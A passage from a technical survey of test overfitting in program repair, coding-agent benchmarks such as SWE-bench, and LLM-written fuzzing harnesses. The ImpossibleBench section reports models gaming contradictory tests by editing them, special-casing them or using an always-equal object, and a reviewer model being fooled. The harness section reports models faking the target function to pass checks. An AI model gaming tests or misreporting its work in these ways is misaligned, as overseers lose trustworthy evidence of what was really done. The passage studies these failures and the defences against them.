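The 105 defects came with one test suite each, so Qi and colleagues had to judge correctness largely by studying the code. Also in 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues published *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, which used a method that was easier to repeat on a large scale. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs that students had written for an introductory course. The instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. One assignment was to find the median of three numbers, and another to count the syllables in a string.

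Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements. The researchers produced the other mostly with KLEE, a tool that generates inputs to exercise a program's different branches. They ran KLEE on the instructor's reference solution, which also supplied the correct outputs. A repair system could use one suite during its search, and the other was held out. A patch that passed the suite used in the search but failed some of the held-out tests was called *overfitting*.

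GenProg and RSRepair (which the paper calls by its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) each found patches for more than half of the programs that failed some of the instructor's tests. But the median patch from each system passed only 75% of the held-out tests. Patches generalised better when the search used more tests. If a program already passed most of its tests, the systems were more likely to break correct behaviour than to fix anything. This is a problem for automated repair because software in use usually passes most of its tests.

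One student's program for finding the median of three numbers shows how a patch can overfit without deleting a whole feature. The program failed one of the six KLEE tests because it returned no answer for the inputs 2, 0 and 1. GenProg's patch added a rule that usually returned the third number when the second was smaller than the first, which gave the right answer, 1, for that test. No other KLEE test had a second number smaller than the first, so the patched program passed all six. But it returned 8 instead of 6 for the inputs 6, 2 and 8. The patched program failed two of the instructor's seven tests, one more than the student's original.

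The patches also generally did worse when the search used the KLEE tests and the result was checked with the instructor's tests. Both suites were small, but the instructor had chosen inputs to represent the different cases in the requirements. The KLEE tests covered every branch of the reference solution but could still miss mistakes in a student's program.

Smith and colleagues also compared the patches with the students' own final submissions. The students had worked under similar conditions, since an automatic grader told them after each submission how many of the instructor's tests their program had passed, but not what the tests were. Their final programs also failed some of the held-out tests, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the students and either repair system. This does not prove that they performed equally well, and the students' results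 varied more. The comparison shows that people can also overfit when they revise a program to raise a test score, even when they can read the requirements, which the repair systems could not.

Two possible remedies had little effect. GenProg normally strips unnecessary edits from a patch before returning it, but this did not reduce overfitting. The researchers also combined three or more patches for the same program by running every patched version and taking the most common output. For GenProg, the combined program was not significantly better than a single patch, because the patches tended to fail in the same ways.

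### Judging patches by formal specifications

Held-out tests still examine only some inputs. With a formal specification, a tool can search all valid inputs for violations or try to prove that there are none. In *Exploring True Test Overfitting in Dynamic Automated Program Repair using Formal Methods* (2021), Nilizadeh, Leavens and colleagues used this approach to judge patches from seven repair systems. They started with Java programs that an automatic tool had verified against formal specifications, and used variants with exactly one bug each. About 59% of the patches were correct.

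The 59% is a share of the patches that the systems produced and leaves out bugs for which they produced none, so it can't be compared directly with two correct repairs for 105 defects. The closest equivalent from Qi and colleagues is five correct patches out of 110 plausible ones, or about 5%, which is still far lower than 59%.

The use of specifications probably doesn't explain the 59% figure. In their 2025 paper *An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, Zemín, Godio and colleagues wrote specifications for the six student assignments and used Pex, a bug-finding tool, to look for inputs that violated them. With the original tests, GenProg patched 127 of 570 buggy programs, but only 30 received a correct patch. That is about 24% of the patched programs, far below 59%, even though these programs were also small and had formal specifications.

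The choice of bugs is a more likely reason. Each Java variant had one bug in a program otherwise known to be correct, so a small edit may often have been enough. Student programs can have several faults, and many of the 105 defects in the GenProg study required new logic. The seven repair systems and the quality of the test suites may also have contributed. Nilizadeh and colleagues did not test these causes separately, so the 59% is best read as a result for one set of tools and bugs.

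Checking patches against specifications has shown how much held-out tests can miss. Zemín and colleagues examined the patches from an earlier study of Angelix, a system that infers from the tests what a piece of code must compute, then uses a logic solver to construct a patch. For three of the student assignments, 422 different patches passed the held-out tests, but Pex found specification violations in 342 of them (81%). The other 80 may not all be correct, because Pex's search is limited and can miss errors.

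The same study's results for Angelix contrast with the GenProg rerun. With 100 or more tests added for each assignment, Angelix patched 36 programs instead of 89, but it fixed 33 correctly instead of 23. Angelix uses the tests to construct its patches, so more tests can lead it to a better patch if its search space contains one. Nopol, another solver-based system, patched 8 programs instead of 32, and its correct fixes stayed at 6. But with about 1,000 or more extra tests per assignment, Angelix ran out of time more often and correctly fixed only 16 programs.

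With the first set of extra tests, GenProg patched 256 programs, twice as many as before, but its correct fixes fell from 30 to 10. Zemín and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of the search, which is hard to accept as a full explanation because any patch that passes the larger suite must also pass the smaller one.

### Generated tests without correct answers

Zemín and colleagues could add hundreds of tests because they had reference solutions to supply the right outputs. A developer with a buggy program usually has no reference solution. Tools can generate as many inputs as the developer wants, but the developer still needs a way to determine the right output for each one, which is known as the oracle problem.

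Many test generators run a program on an input, record the output and write a test that requires the same output. If the program has a bug, the test may therefore require a wrong answer. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a function that should add two numbers but subtracts the second when the first is 10. A generator records the correct answer, 10, for the inputs 5 and 5, but records 2 instead of 18 for 10 and 8. A repair system that has to pass the second test must preserve the bug.

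They designed a method called UnsatGuided to make use of such tests anyway. It starts with a patch that Nopol built from the developers' own tests, then adds the generated tests one at a time and runs Nopol again after each. UnsatGuided keeps the test if Nopol finds a new patch within twice the time it needed for the first one. Otherwise it discards the test, on the assumption that the test probably contradicts the developers' tests.

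In the addition example, suppose a developer's test requires 10 + 1 to equal 11, and Nopol can repair the function only by changing the condition for subtracting. If the condition can refer only to the first number, no condition makes the function return 11 for 10 and 1 but 2 for 10 and 8, so UnsatGuided discards the wrong test, which expects 2. If the condition can also refer to the second number, Nopol can satisfy both tests by subtracting only when the first number is 10 and the second is greater than 1. UnsatGuided then keeps the wrong test, and most of the bug remains in the repaired function.

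Yu and colleagues distinguish two ways a patch can overfit. It can introduce a *regression*, breaking something that worked before, or it can be an *incomplete fix*, which corrects the bug for only some inputs. They tested UnsatGuided on 224 real bugs in Java programs. Nopol found an initial patch for 42 of them. Generated tests revealed regressions in 19 of these patches and incomplete fixes in 13; six patches had both. The researchers detected the incomplete fixes by replacing the tests' wrong expected outputs with those of the developers' corrected program, which would not exist for a new bug.

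UnsatGuided reduced regressions for 16 of the 19 patches and removed all the detected ones for six. It made little difference to incomplete fixes, improving two and making two others worse. This is because the old program's recorded outputs can show when a patch breaks something that already worked, but they are wrong on the inputs affected by the bug, and UnsatGuided had no other source of correct outputs.

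Discarding contradictory tests did not solve this. For 17 of the 42 bugs, the generator produced at least one test that expected buggy behaviour. UnsatGuided removed all such tests for only four of these bugs, and for those four, Nopol's first patch already handled the affected inputs correctly. For the other 13, the first patch still gave wrong answers on some of the affected inputs, and UnsatGuided removed few or none of the wrong tests. The method therefore removed wrong tests mainly when the developers' tests already specified the correct behaviour.

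The researchers read the code and judged that two of the 42 initial patches were correct and that UnsatGuided turned one more into a correct patch. Another 14 were wrong even though they passed every generated test. The extra searches usually took an hour or less per bug, but three bugs took more than ten hours each.

*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that this kind of failure is unavoidable without a full specification, because a test suite only partly defines correct behaviour. Developers can still reduce these failures by finding another way to check patches. Yu and colleagues describe one tool that looks for inputs on which a patch changes the program's behaviour and asks a person for the correct output. Another uses fuzzing to reject patches that cause crashes or memory errors.

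## Stronger and hidden tests for patches written by language models

Unlike GenProg, a language model can read a bug report and the surrounding code, so it doesn't depend on tests alone to work out what a patch should do. But tests still determine whether the patch counts as correct. Researchers often compare coding agents, language models that can edit files and run programs, on the SWE-bench benchmark or one of its successors. The tests in these benchmarks accept some wrong patches and reject some correct ones.

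### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each began as an *issue*, a bug report or feature request on the code-hosting site GitHub. A developer resolved the issue with a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to the code and its tests. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests or the developer's fix, called the *reference patch*.

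The benchmark grades the model's patch with two groups of tests, and the patch must pass all of them. Tests in the first group failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, so they should show whether the patch resolves the issue. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, so they should show whether the patch broke anything else.

The tests for an issue come from the pull request that fixed it, where they only had to confirm that one fix worked. The people who wrote them had no reason to rule out wrong fixes that nobody had proposed, or to allow for correct ones that behaved a little differently. The benchmark uses the same tests to judge patches from dozens of agents. A wrong patch may pass because no test covers the input it mishandles, or a correct one may fail over the wording of an error message.

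SWE-bench also skips many of the tests a project already has, because it runs only the test files that the pull request changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) ran all of the developers' tests on 877 passing patches from three systems, and on average 7.8% failed. One of the failing patches changed how the web framework Django encodes session data. It failed an existing test of the function that decodes the data, but SWE-bench did not run the file containing that test.

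The 877 patches were for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in 2024. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to find tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests, and left those tasks out. Most of the studies below also use this set.

### Passing a visible test and failing the hidden ones

A developer with a new bug has no hidden tests to check a patch against, so some repair systems ask a language model to write a test from the issue and then look for a patch that passes it. Ahmed and colleagues measured how often such patches fail SWE-bench's hidden tests, using 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. With Claude, 50 of the 229 patches that passed the generated test (21.8%) failed the hidden tests, and with GPT-4o the failure rate was 33.0%.

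For the remaining tasks, the researchers ran a refinement loop of up to 15 rounds. The model saw the generated test and the error logs, and could revise either the patch or the test. With Claude, this produced 22 more patches that passed. The paper's text reports that 14 of them failed the hidden tests, while a table lists 15. The rise to 25.5% mentioned earlier (64 wrong patches out of 251) is consistent with 14.

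About two thirds of the refined patches were therefore wrong, compared with about a fifth of the first attempts. Some had clearly overfitted to the visible test. In a task about quotation marks in the astronomy library astropy, the model called a text-replacement function three times just to pass it. But the loop handled only tasks where the first patch had failed the test. Those tasks were probably harder, which would make more of the accepted patches wrong even without overfitting.

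A further experiment suggests that this selection mattered. The researchers hid the test and the logs, so the model knew only that its patch had not passed. Fewer patches then passed the generated test, but of those that did, 8 of Claude's 14 and 11 of GPT-4o's 16 still failed the hidden tests. The numbers are small, but they offer little evidence that the patches failed mainly because the models could see the test.

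Refinement also helped less than it seemed to. In the table, seven of Claude's refined patches passed the hidden tests, but one of those tasks already had a correct patch before refinement. In two other tasks, refinement replaced a correct patch with a wrong one, so the net gain was four.

### Tests that contradict the task

In these results, a model that misunderstood the bug looks the same as one that understood it and fitted the test anyway. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separated the two by giving models tests that contradict the task. In "one-off" versions, one test expects a wrong value. In "conflicting" versions, two tests require different results from the same input. The researchers told models to follow the written description and to stop and report any test that contradicted it, so a model could pass only by gaming the tests.

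GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions of short programming-contest problems. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that detected a particular test or counted how often it had been called. In one task, the tests required an error code to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 wrapped the error code in an object that counted as equal to any string.

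The models could read and edit the test files in these runs. When the researchers hid the tests, gaming fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and prevented editing. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had gamed mainly by changing tests. Models could still write special code for the tests they could read.

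Another measure was to let the model end the task by asking for human help. This reduced gaming on the conflicting versions from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Using another language model to review the transcripts worked less well. The reviewers caught 42% to 65% of the gaming on SWE-bench tasks. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 made a change that contradicted the issue and justified it as backward compatibility, which the reviewer accepted.

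These rates show that hiding tests is effective against tricks aimed at a particular test. They don't measure how often models game ordinary tasks, because a model cannot pass an impossible task honestly. SWE-bench already hides its tests, yet many wrong patches still pass because the tests don't cover the inputs on which those patches fail.

### Comparing a patch with the reference

A wrong patch must behave differently from a correct one on some input, so a benchmark's reference patch can help find inputs that expose wrong patches. Wang, Pradel and Liu built PatchDiff to search for such differences. It first traces the project's own tests to find functions that lead to the changed code. It then shows a language model both patches along with one of these functions at a time, up to ten in total, and asks for tests that one patch will pass and the other will fail. PatchDiff runs each test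 20 times with each patch, and keeps it only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

PatchDiff found a difference for 29.6% of the 877 patches. One was for SymPy, an algebra library. According to the issue, SymPy wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user turned off automatic evaluation and created a point with integer coordinates. The candidate patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error and passed the benchmark's tests, but SymPy would now also accept points that did have imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff generated a test that tried to create one. SymPy raised the correct error with the reference patch but not with the candidate. GenProg had made a similar mistake when it removed libtiff's overflow check.

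*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also compares candidate patches with the reference patch. A language model reads the issue and the project, chooses where new tests belong, and writes them. When the reference and a candidate get different results on these tests, two researchers review the tests and patches. The paper reports 36 tasks with inadequate tests, 26 of them in SWE-bench Verified.

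One of these tasks was to make a curve-fitting function in the charting library seaborn handle missing data. The original test had gaps in both the *x* and *y* values. One agent's patch removed the gaps from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed a new one in which only *x* had a gap.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found a fault in the software that read the test results. It misread the names of some tests, including those whose log entries ran over two lines, so some failures did not count, as with GenProg's PHP tests. Correcting the software exposed 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified, almost as many as the 92 that the new tests exposed. Across SWE-bench Verified and a smaller benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, the study found 345 wrong patches that had counted as correct.

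### Using wrong patches to improve the tests

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for weak tests more aggressively. Their system works in two stages and uses GPT-5 for both.

In the first stage, the model writes new tests from the issue, the reference patch and the original tests. The system then uses *program slicing* to find related code that the tests may have missed. It starts from the lines that the reference patch changed and follows the program's data and decisions backward and forward. If the patch changes how a program computes a total, for example, the slice includes the lines that supply the numbers and the lines that use the total. The system stays within the same function or class to keep the slice small. It records which lines in the slice the tests run, and asks the model to write tests that run the rest.

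A test can run a faulty line without checking its result, so the second stage uses *mutation testing*, a technique from the 1970s. Testers plant a fault in a program, for instance by changing a plus sign to a minus, and run the tests. If the tests still pass, they missed the fault. SWE-ABS asks the model for subtler faults, in wrong patches that seem to fix the issue and pass the existing tests. A majority of three model judgements determines whether each patch concerns the issue and behaves differently from the reference. When a wrong patch passes, the model writes a test that rejects it but accepts the reference.

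One such task concerned a type of astronomy data file in which NO marks a missing value. A correct patch had to make astropy accept the marker in any mix of capital and small letters. The planted patch accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed because the existing tests used only the first two spellings.

Another task was to make Django pass the database password in an environment variable when it starts the command-line program for PostgreSQL. Python requires environment variables to be strings, so the reference patch converts the password with `str(passwd)`, but 25 of the agents' patches passed on `passwd` unchanged. The original test used only the password `'secret'`, which is already a string, so both versions gave the same result. An integer password such as 123456 works with the reference patch but causes an error with the others. SWE-ABS added a test with a password that was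 not a string, and all 25 patches failed it.

The new test exposes a real difference, but whether the 25 patches deserved to fail is debatable. A Django user who enters a numeric password without quotation marks would hit the problem. But the issue, as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it, does not mention such passwords. The requirement to handle them comes from the reference patch.

Yu, Cao and colleagues collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked systems on SWE-bench Verified. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. UTBoost's tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches.

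Most of the effect came from the tests that the model wrote at the start, which alone rejected at least one passing patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Slicing, which produced tests that reached more of the code, raised the number of tasks to 198. Tests aimed at specific wrong patches, which had been planted, raised it to 251.

### When a different patch is also correct

A patch can differ from the reference and still be correct. Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of the patches that PatchDiff had found to behave differently from the reference. They judged 22 (28.6%) certainly wrong and four correct. They could not classify the other 51, mostly because the issue did not specify the behaviour that differed.

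For instance, one issue reported a crash when users of the plotting library matplotlib saved a figure in a form that Python could reload. Both patches stopped the crash, but only the reference patch kept the reloaded figure's canvas, the object it is drawn on, accessible through the figure. The issue did not specify either behaviour. Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong, counting only clear errors and including patches that failed the developers' other tests. That is well below the 29.6% for which PatchDiff found a difference.

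One way SWE-ABS tries to avoid rejecting correct alternative patches is by having the model review its first tests for details that the issue doesn't require, such as exact wording or a particular order. One test for astropy required an entire error message word for word. The relaxed version checked only for a few key words and the names of the two columns involved.

The planted patches are the other safeguard. The model sometimes tries to plant a fault but writes a patch equivalent to the reference. If that patch fails a test, the test is probably too strict, and the model relaxes it until both patches pass.

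Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that, despite these safeguards, 53 tasks had tests that required details of the reference patch. In one, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying certain values. The developer's fix happened to limit the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test enforced that limit, although resolving the issue only required stopping the crash.

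The researchers corrected the tests for these tasks by hand before calculating the main results. Leaving out the 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, which is still 15% of the total. The researchers describe the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

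### Benchmarks that reject correct patches

The original benchmark tests can also be too strict. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in another 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description did not mention.

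One task was to make the code checker pylint show type information in its diagrams. The tests imported `get_annotation`, a function that the developer had created but the issue did not mention, so a correct patch that used another name would fail. In a SymPy task, the original pull request had fixed three issues. The model received only one of them, but had to pass tests for all three.

OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because models often failed to solve them, so the 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. Still, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, have serious faults, even though software developers had already screened them.

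A model can sometimes pass an unfair test because its training data included the answer. One Django task required a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the parameter and the Django version that introduced it. Strict tests can therefore reward memory over repair skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer, harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

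OpenAI withdrew that recommendation a few months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found that 27.4% were broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 34.1%. Many of the tasks had overly strict tests or left out requirements that the tests enforced. Others had tests that were too weak, which the engineers chose as the main problem more often than any other in 9.4% of all the tasks.

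The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have passed them because the tests were weak, or because it guessed or had memorized details missing from the description.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) measures how much overly strict tests lower scores. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests, and Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only when both models judged its tests too strict. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. On a separate set of tasks with known answers, the method caught 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the others.

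One flagged task was to stop Django from crashing when someone submitted an extremely large year, month or day. The test required the result to be exactly "0-0-0". A patch that returned the submitted values, as Django already did for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the issue, and 61% passed. But any looser test will let more patches through, including wrong ones. To measure this, they also had Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches for those tasks then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

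If all the newly passing patches were correct, the scores of the 30 highest-ranked systems would rise by a median of 9 percentage points. Some of these patches are probably wrong, so this is an upper limit. The tests from SWE-ABS lower the scores of 30 leading systems by an average of 14.6 points, but some of the patches they reject may be correct. Neither correction produces a true score, because the two work in opposite directions and both are uncertain.

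### Newer benchmarks and models

Harder tasks do not necessarily come with better tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. In 65% of them, the SWE-ABS tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests, compared with 50% for SWE-bench Verified. The comparison slightly favours SWE-bench Verified, because the SWE-Bench Pro sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed. Even so, it provides no evidence that SWE-Bench Pro's tests were stronger.

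PatchDiff, UTBoost and SWE-ABS all need a reference patch, so they can improve a benchmark but can't help with a bug that nobody has fixed. For such a bug, the model has to write tests from the issue and the existing code. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well newer models do this. They collected 82,579 patches by coding agents for 619 tasks and used the official tests to label each patch correct or wrong, after removing tasks whose official tests seemed too weak or too strict. The table shows how tests written by three of the models classified the patches. The last column counts tasks where the tests reproduced the bug, accepted the reference patch and classified every other patch correctly.

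| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |

GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected more wrong patches than any others in the study, but they also rejected about half of the correct ones. In the earlier formula, *s* is about 0.50 and *f* is at most 0.11, so on average a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by at least 4.4. That helps in a long search, but if a system has only one patch and it is correct, the system would still discard it about half the time.

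Training can improve these tests. Lu and colleagues trained a much smaller model on examples of test-writing, selected by how well the resulting tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. The training roughly tripled the share of tasks that the model judged without error.

Some of the errors come from gaps in the issues. One task was to change a setting in the Caddy web server that lists several network addresses. GPT-5.6-sol wrote a test that correctly failed on the old code and passed with the reference patch. But the test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests checked, so it accepted some patches that they rejected. It also required an error when the setting was empty, which the official tests did not, so it rejected some patches that they accepted. The issue mentioned neither the order nor the empty case, so the model could not have learned from it what the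 official tests would require.

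## Fuzzing harnesses that build and run without testing the target

A fuzzer looks for failures such as crashes, so it doesn't need the expected results that a model has to work out when it writes tests from a bug report. But to fuzz a single function in a software library, someone has to write a harness, a small program that turns the fuzzer's bytes into a call to that function. Language models can now write harnesses in large numbers. Systems commonly accept a harness after checking that it calls the target function, runs briefly without crashing and reaches new code, but a harness can pass all three checks without ever running the target.

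### What a harness has to do

The fuzzer runs the harness repeatedly, each time with a different string of bytes. According to *How Effective Are They?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), every harness must prepare the target's arguments and anything else the target depends on, call the target, and then free memory and other resources. It can also reject inputs of an unsuitable length, call more functions, or check the result for errors that don't cause a crash.

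If the target takes only a block of bytes, the harness can pass it the fuzzer's input directly. But many C functions expect objects that other functions in the same library must first create. In *No Harness, No Problem*, Sherman and Nagy examined harnesses that an earlier generator, Hopper, had written for the geometry library libGEOS. A program that uses libGEOS should install an error handler, check that each new shape exists before using it, and free each object only once. Hopper's harnesses broke all of these rules, and their crashes were caused by this misuse rather than bugs in libGEOS.

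Some functions can't be tested until the harness sets up a whole environment for them. Zhang and colleagues tried five language models on 86 functions, and for five of the functions no model produced a working harness. One target, from the terminal program tmux, needed a correctly linked session, window and pane. Some network functions needed a running server or client.

This work takes time and knowledge of the project, so a lot of code isn't fuzzed. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects, but *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu et al., 2025) reports that the harnesses for many of them still miss large parts of the code. Google built OSS-Fuzz-Gen to fill these gaps with harnesses written by language models. Some of these harnesses work well. Google (2024) reported that AI-generated harnesses had found several vulnerabilities, including one in the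 encryption library OpenSSL.

### Three checks and how a harness can pass them

*Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies three systems: OSS-Fuzz-Gen, Sherpa, and LLM4FDG, the paper's name for the method of Zhang and colleagues. OSS-Fuzz-Gen and LLM4FDG use the same refinement loop. The model receives the target's declaration, often with its source code and examples of code that calls it, and writes a harness. The system compiles the harness and returns any errors for the model to fix. Once the harness compiles, the system validates it and returns any failures in the same way.

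Sherpa leaves the whole process to a coding agent. It succeeded on only 9 of 85 functions, partly because the agent often failed to fix build errors. In other cases, Sherpa created a new harness but the agent kept using the project's original one. An existing harness can build, run and cover plenty of code, so checking only those results would not reveal that the new harness went unused.

Validation usually starts by checking that the harness calls the target, but a call in the source code doesn't guarantee that the program reaches it or that the fuzzer's input affects it. Zhang and colleagues describe harnesses in which the fuzzer varied a file's name instead of its contents. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for HarfBuzz, a text layout library, that read a pointer's memory address instead of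 the fuzzer's data. The paper reports that a one-character correction raised line coverage, the share of lines that run, 29-fold.

The system then fuzzes the harness for 30 or 60 seconds and rejects it if it crashes. This catches many harnesses that misuse the target, but a harness that returns immediately will still pass. *JANUS* (2026), which describes a harness generator for Android libraries, warns that agents readily mark a run as successful even if it never entered the target's main code.

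Finally, the system checks that coverage rises during the run. This rules out a harness that always does the same thing. But the newly covered code may be in the setup or cleanup, or in the part of the library that handles invalid input, so coverage can rise while the target remains untested.

A harness for libyaml, a library that reads and writes the YAML data format, would have passed all three checks. It was meant to test the code that writes YAML by reading each input as a series of events, sending each event to the writing code, then reading the output back to see whether the events matched. A helper function that copied events returned 1 for success, but the harness treated 1 as failure and jumped to the cleanup code, so it never sent any events to be written and never ran the comparison. The harness still compiled, ran without crashing and gained coverage in the code that reads YAML,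 according to FuzzingBrain, the blog of the researchers who found the mistake. It had been on OSS-Fuzz for years. After an exclamation mark was added to reverse the condition, a one-minute run covered 2,479 branches between blocks of code, up from 166.

The HarfBuzz and libyaml harnesses were already in use on OSS-Fuzz, where people write and review most harnesses, so these mistakes are not unique to language models. Sheng and colleagues audited 586 harnesses from 70 projects and reported faults in 53, and the projects' maintainers confirmed 45 of those. One harness called OpenSSL's functions in the wrong order. After the researchers corrected it, the fuzzer found a memory error that had been in OpenSSL for more than 25 years.

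Zhang and colleagues caught such mistakes with tests written by hand for each function. For all 86 functions, the tests checked that the harness called the target. For 29 of them, about a third, the tests also checked that the fuzzer's data reached the right argument (8 functions), that the harness called other necessary functions (16), or that it set up the right environment (5). Hand-written tests are practical in a study, but a system meant to generate harnesses for any function can't depend on someone writing them first.

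### When models invented the target

Yang and colleagues found that when a model couldn't find the right function or header file (the file that declares a library's functions), it sometimes defined a function with the target's name inside the harness. The harness could then pass because it compiled and called a function with the right name. But the model had written that function itself, so fuzzing it could reveal nothing about the library.

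They measured how often this happened on 85 of the functions from the earlier study. Each model had up to three attempts per function, and a function counted as a success if at least one harness passed. The minimal context included only the target's declaration and brief error messages, while the fuller context added header files and examples of code that used the target. In the table, "genuine" means only that the harness passed the other checks and did not define the target itself.

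| Model and context | Passed without a check for fakes | Fake | Genuine | Passed with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, minimal | 56 | 6 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, fuller | 64 | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal | 56 | 10 | 46 | 49 |
| GPT-5 Mini, fuller | 70 | 5 | 65 | 67 |
| Qwen3-Coder, minimal | 57 | 13 | 44 | 49 |
| Qwen3-Coder, fuller | 64 | 3 | 61 | 61 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, minimal | 61 | 24 | 37 | 42 |
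| DeepSeek V3.2, fuller | 70 | 23 | 47 | 57 |

With minimal context and no check for fakes, DeepSeek appeared to be the best of the four models, but it produced the fewest genuine harnesses. Fuller context greatly reduced the other three models' fakes, presumably because they could now find the real function. It hardly helped DeepSeek, and about a third of its passing harnesses were still fake.

Yang and colleagues added a check that uses the parser Tree-sitter to turn the harness's source code into a syntax tree. Unlike a simple search for the target's name, the tree distinguishes function definitions from function calls. If the harness defines a function with the same name as the target, the system rejects the harness and the model tries again.

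With this check, GPT-5 Mini produced 49 genuine harnesses under minimal context, three more than without it. The search for a function ends when a fake passes, so rejecting the fake gives the model more chances to write a real harness. The difference of three could be due to chance, because outputs vary from run to run. But the number of genuine harnesses didn't fall in any of the eight comparisons, and DeepSeek's rose from 47 to 57 under fuller context.

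Stricter tests had not led GenProg to any new correct patches, but a stricter check led to more real successes with the language models, because they could write a genuine harness for some of the functions they had first faked.

### HarnessAgent's results on 243 functions

Yang and colleagues combined the check with two other improvements in their system, HarnessAgent. HarnessAgent gives the model seven tools for searching the project, for example to find a function's definition or the functions that create a certain type of object. It also tries to separate errors in the harness from errors in the project's build settings, so that the model doesn't rewrite correct code because the compiler couldn't find a file.

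They tested it on one function from each of 65 C projects and 178 C++ projects, with GPT-5 Mini as the model. All the systems in the comparison used the check for fakes. The table shows the share of functions for which each system produced a passing harness within three attempts.

| System | C functions | C++ functions |
|---|---|---|
| HarnessAgent | 87.7% | 81.5% |
| LLM4FDG | 69.2% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini with error messages only | 60.0% | 55.1% |
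| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | 55.4% | 54.5% |
| Sherpa | 18.5% | 24.7% |

The researchers then removed parts of HarnessAgent one at a time. Without the check for fakes, the success rate fell by 12.3 percentage points for C and 18.0 for C++. A fake could then end the search early, and the final count presumably still excluded it. Removing the tool that finds header files had the largest effect, lowering the rates by 16.9 and 21.4 points. Removing the sorting of build errors lowered them by about 6 and 8 points.

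Passing these checks didn't guarantee that a harness tested its target. Yang and colleagues fuzzed the harnesses for an hour and measured coverage in the target alone. For each input, they reset the coverage counters when the program entered the target and read them when it left, which excluded the setup and cleanup code. With HarnessAgent, 75.0% of the harnesses increased coverage of the target, but 12.5% never reached it. For LLM4FDG, the figures were 69.2% and 18.4%. The remaining harnesses crashed or reached the target without increasing its coverage.

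About one in eight of HarnessAgent's harnesses therefore did nothing useful, even though the system had checked for fakes. A system could catch these by measuring whether execution reaches the target before accepting a harness. In an experiment by Sheng and colleagues, a system called QuartetFuzz had a model write inputs designed to expose faults in its own harness and use a debugger to see whether they reached the target. QuartetFuzz produced working harnesses for 96 of 100 functions with these probes and 84 without them. The 12 lost without the probes all compiled and ran but never reached their targets.

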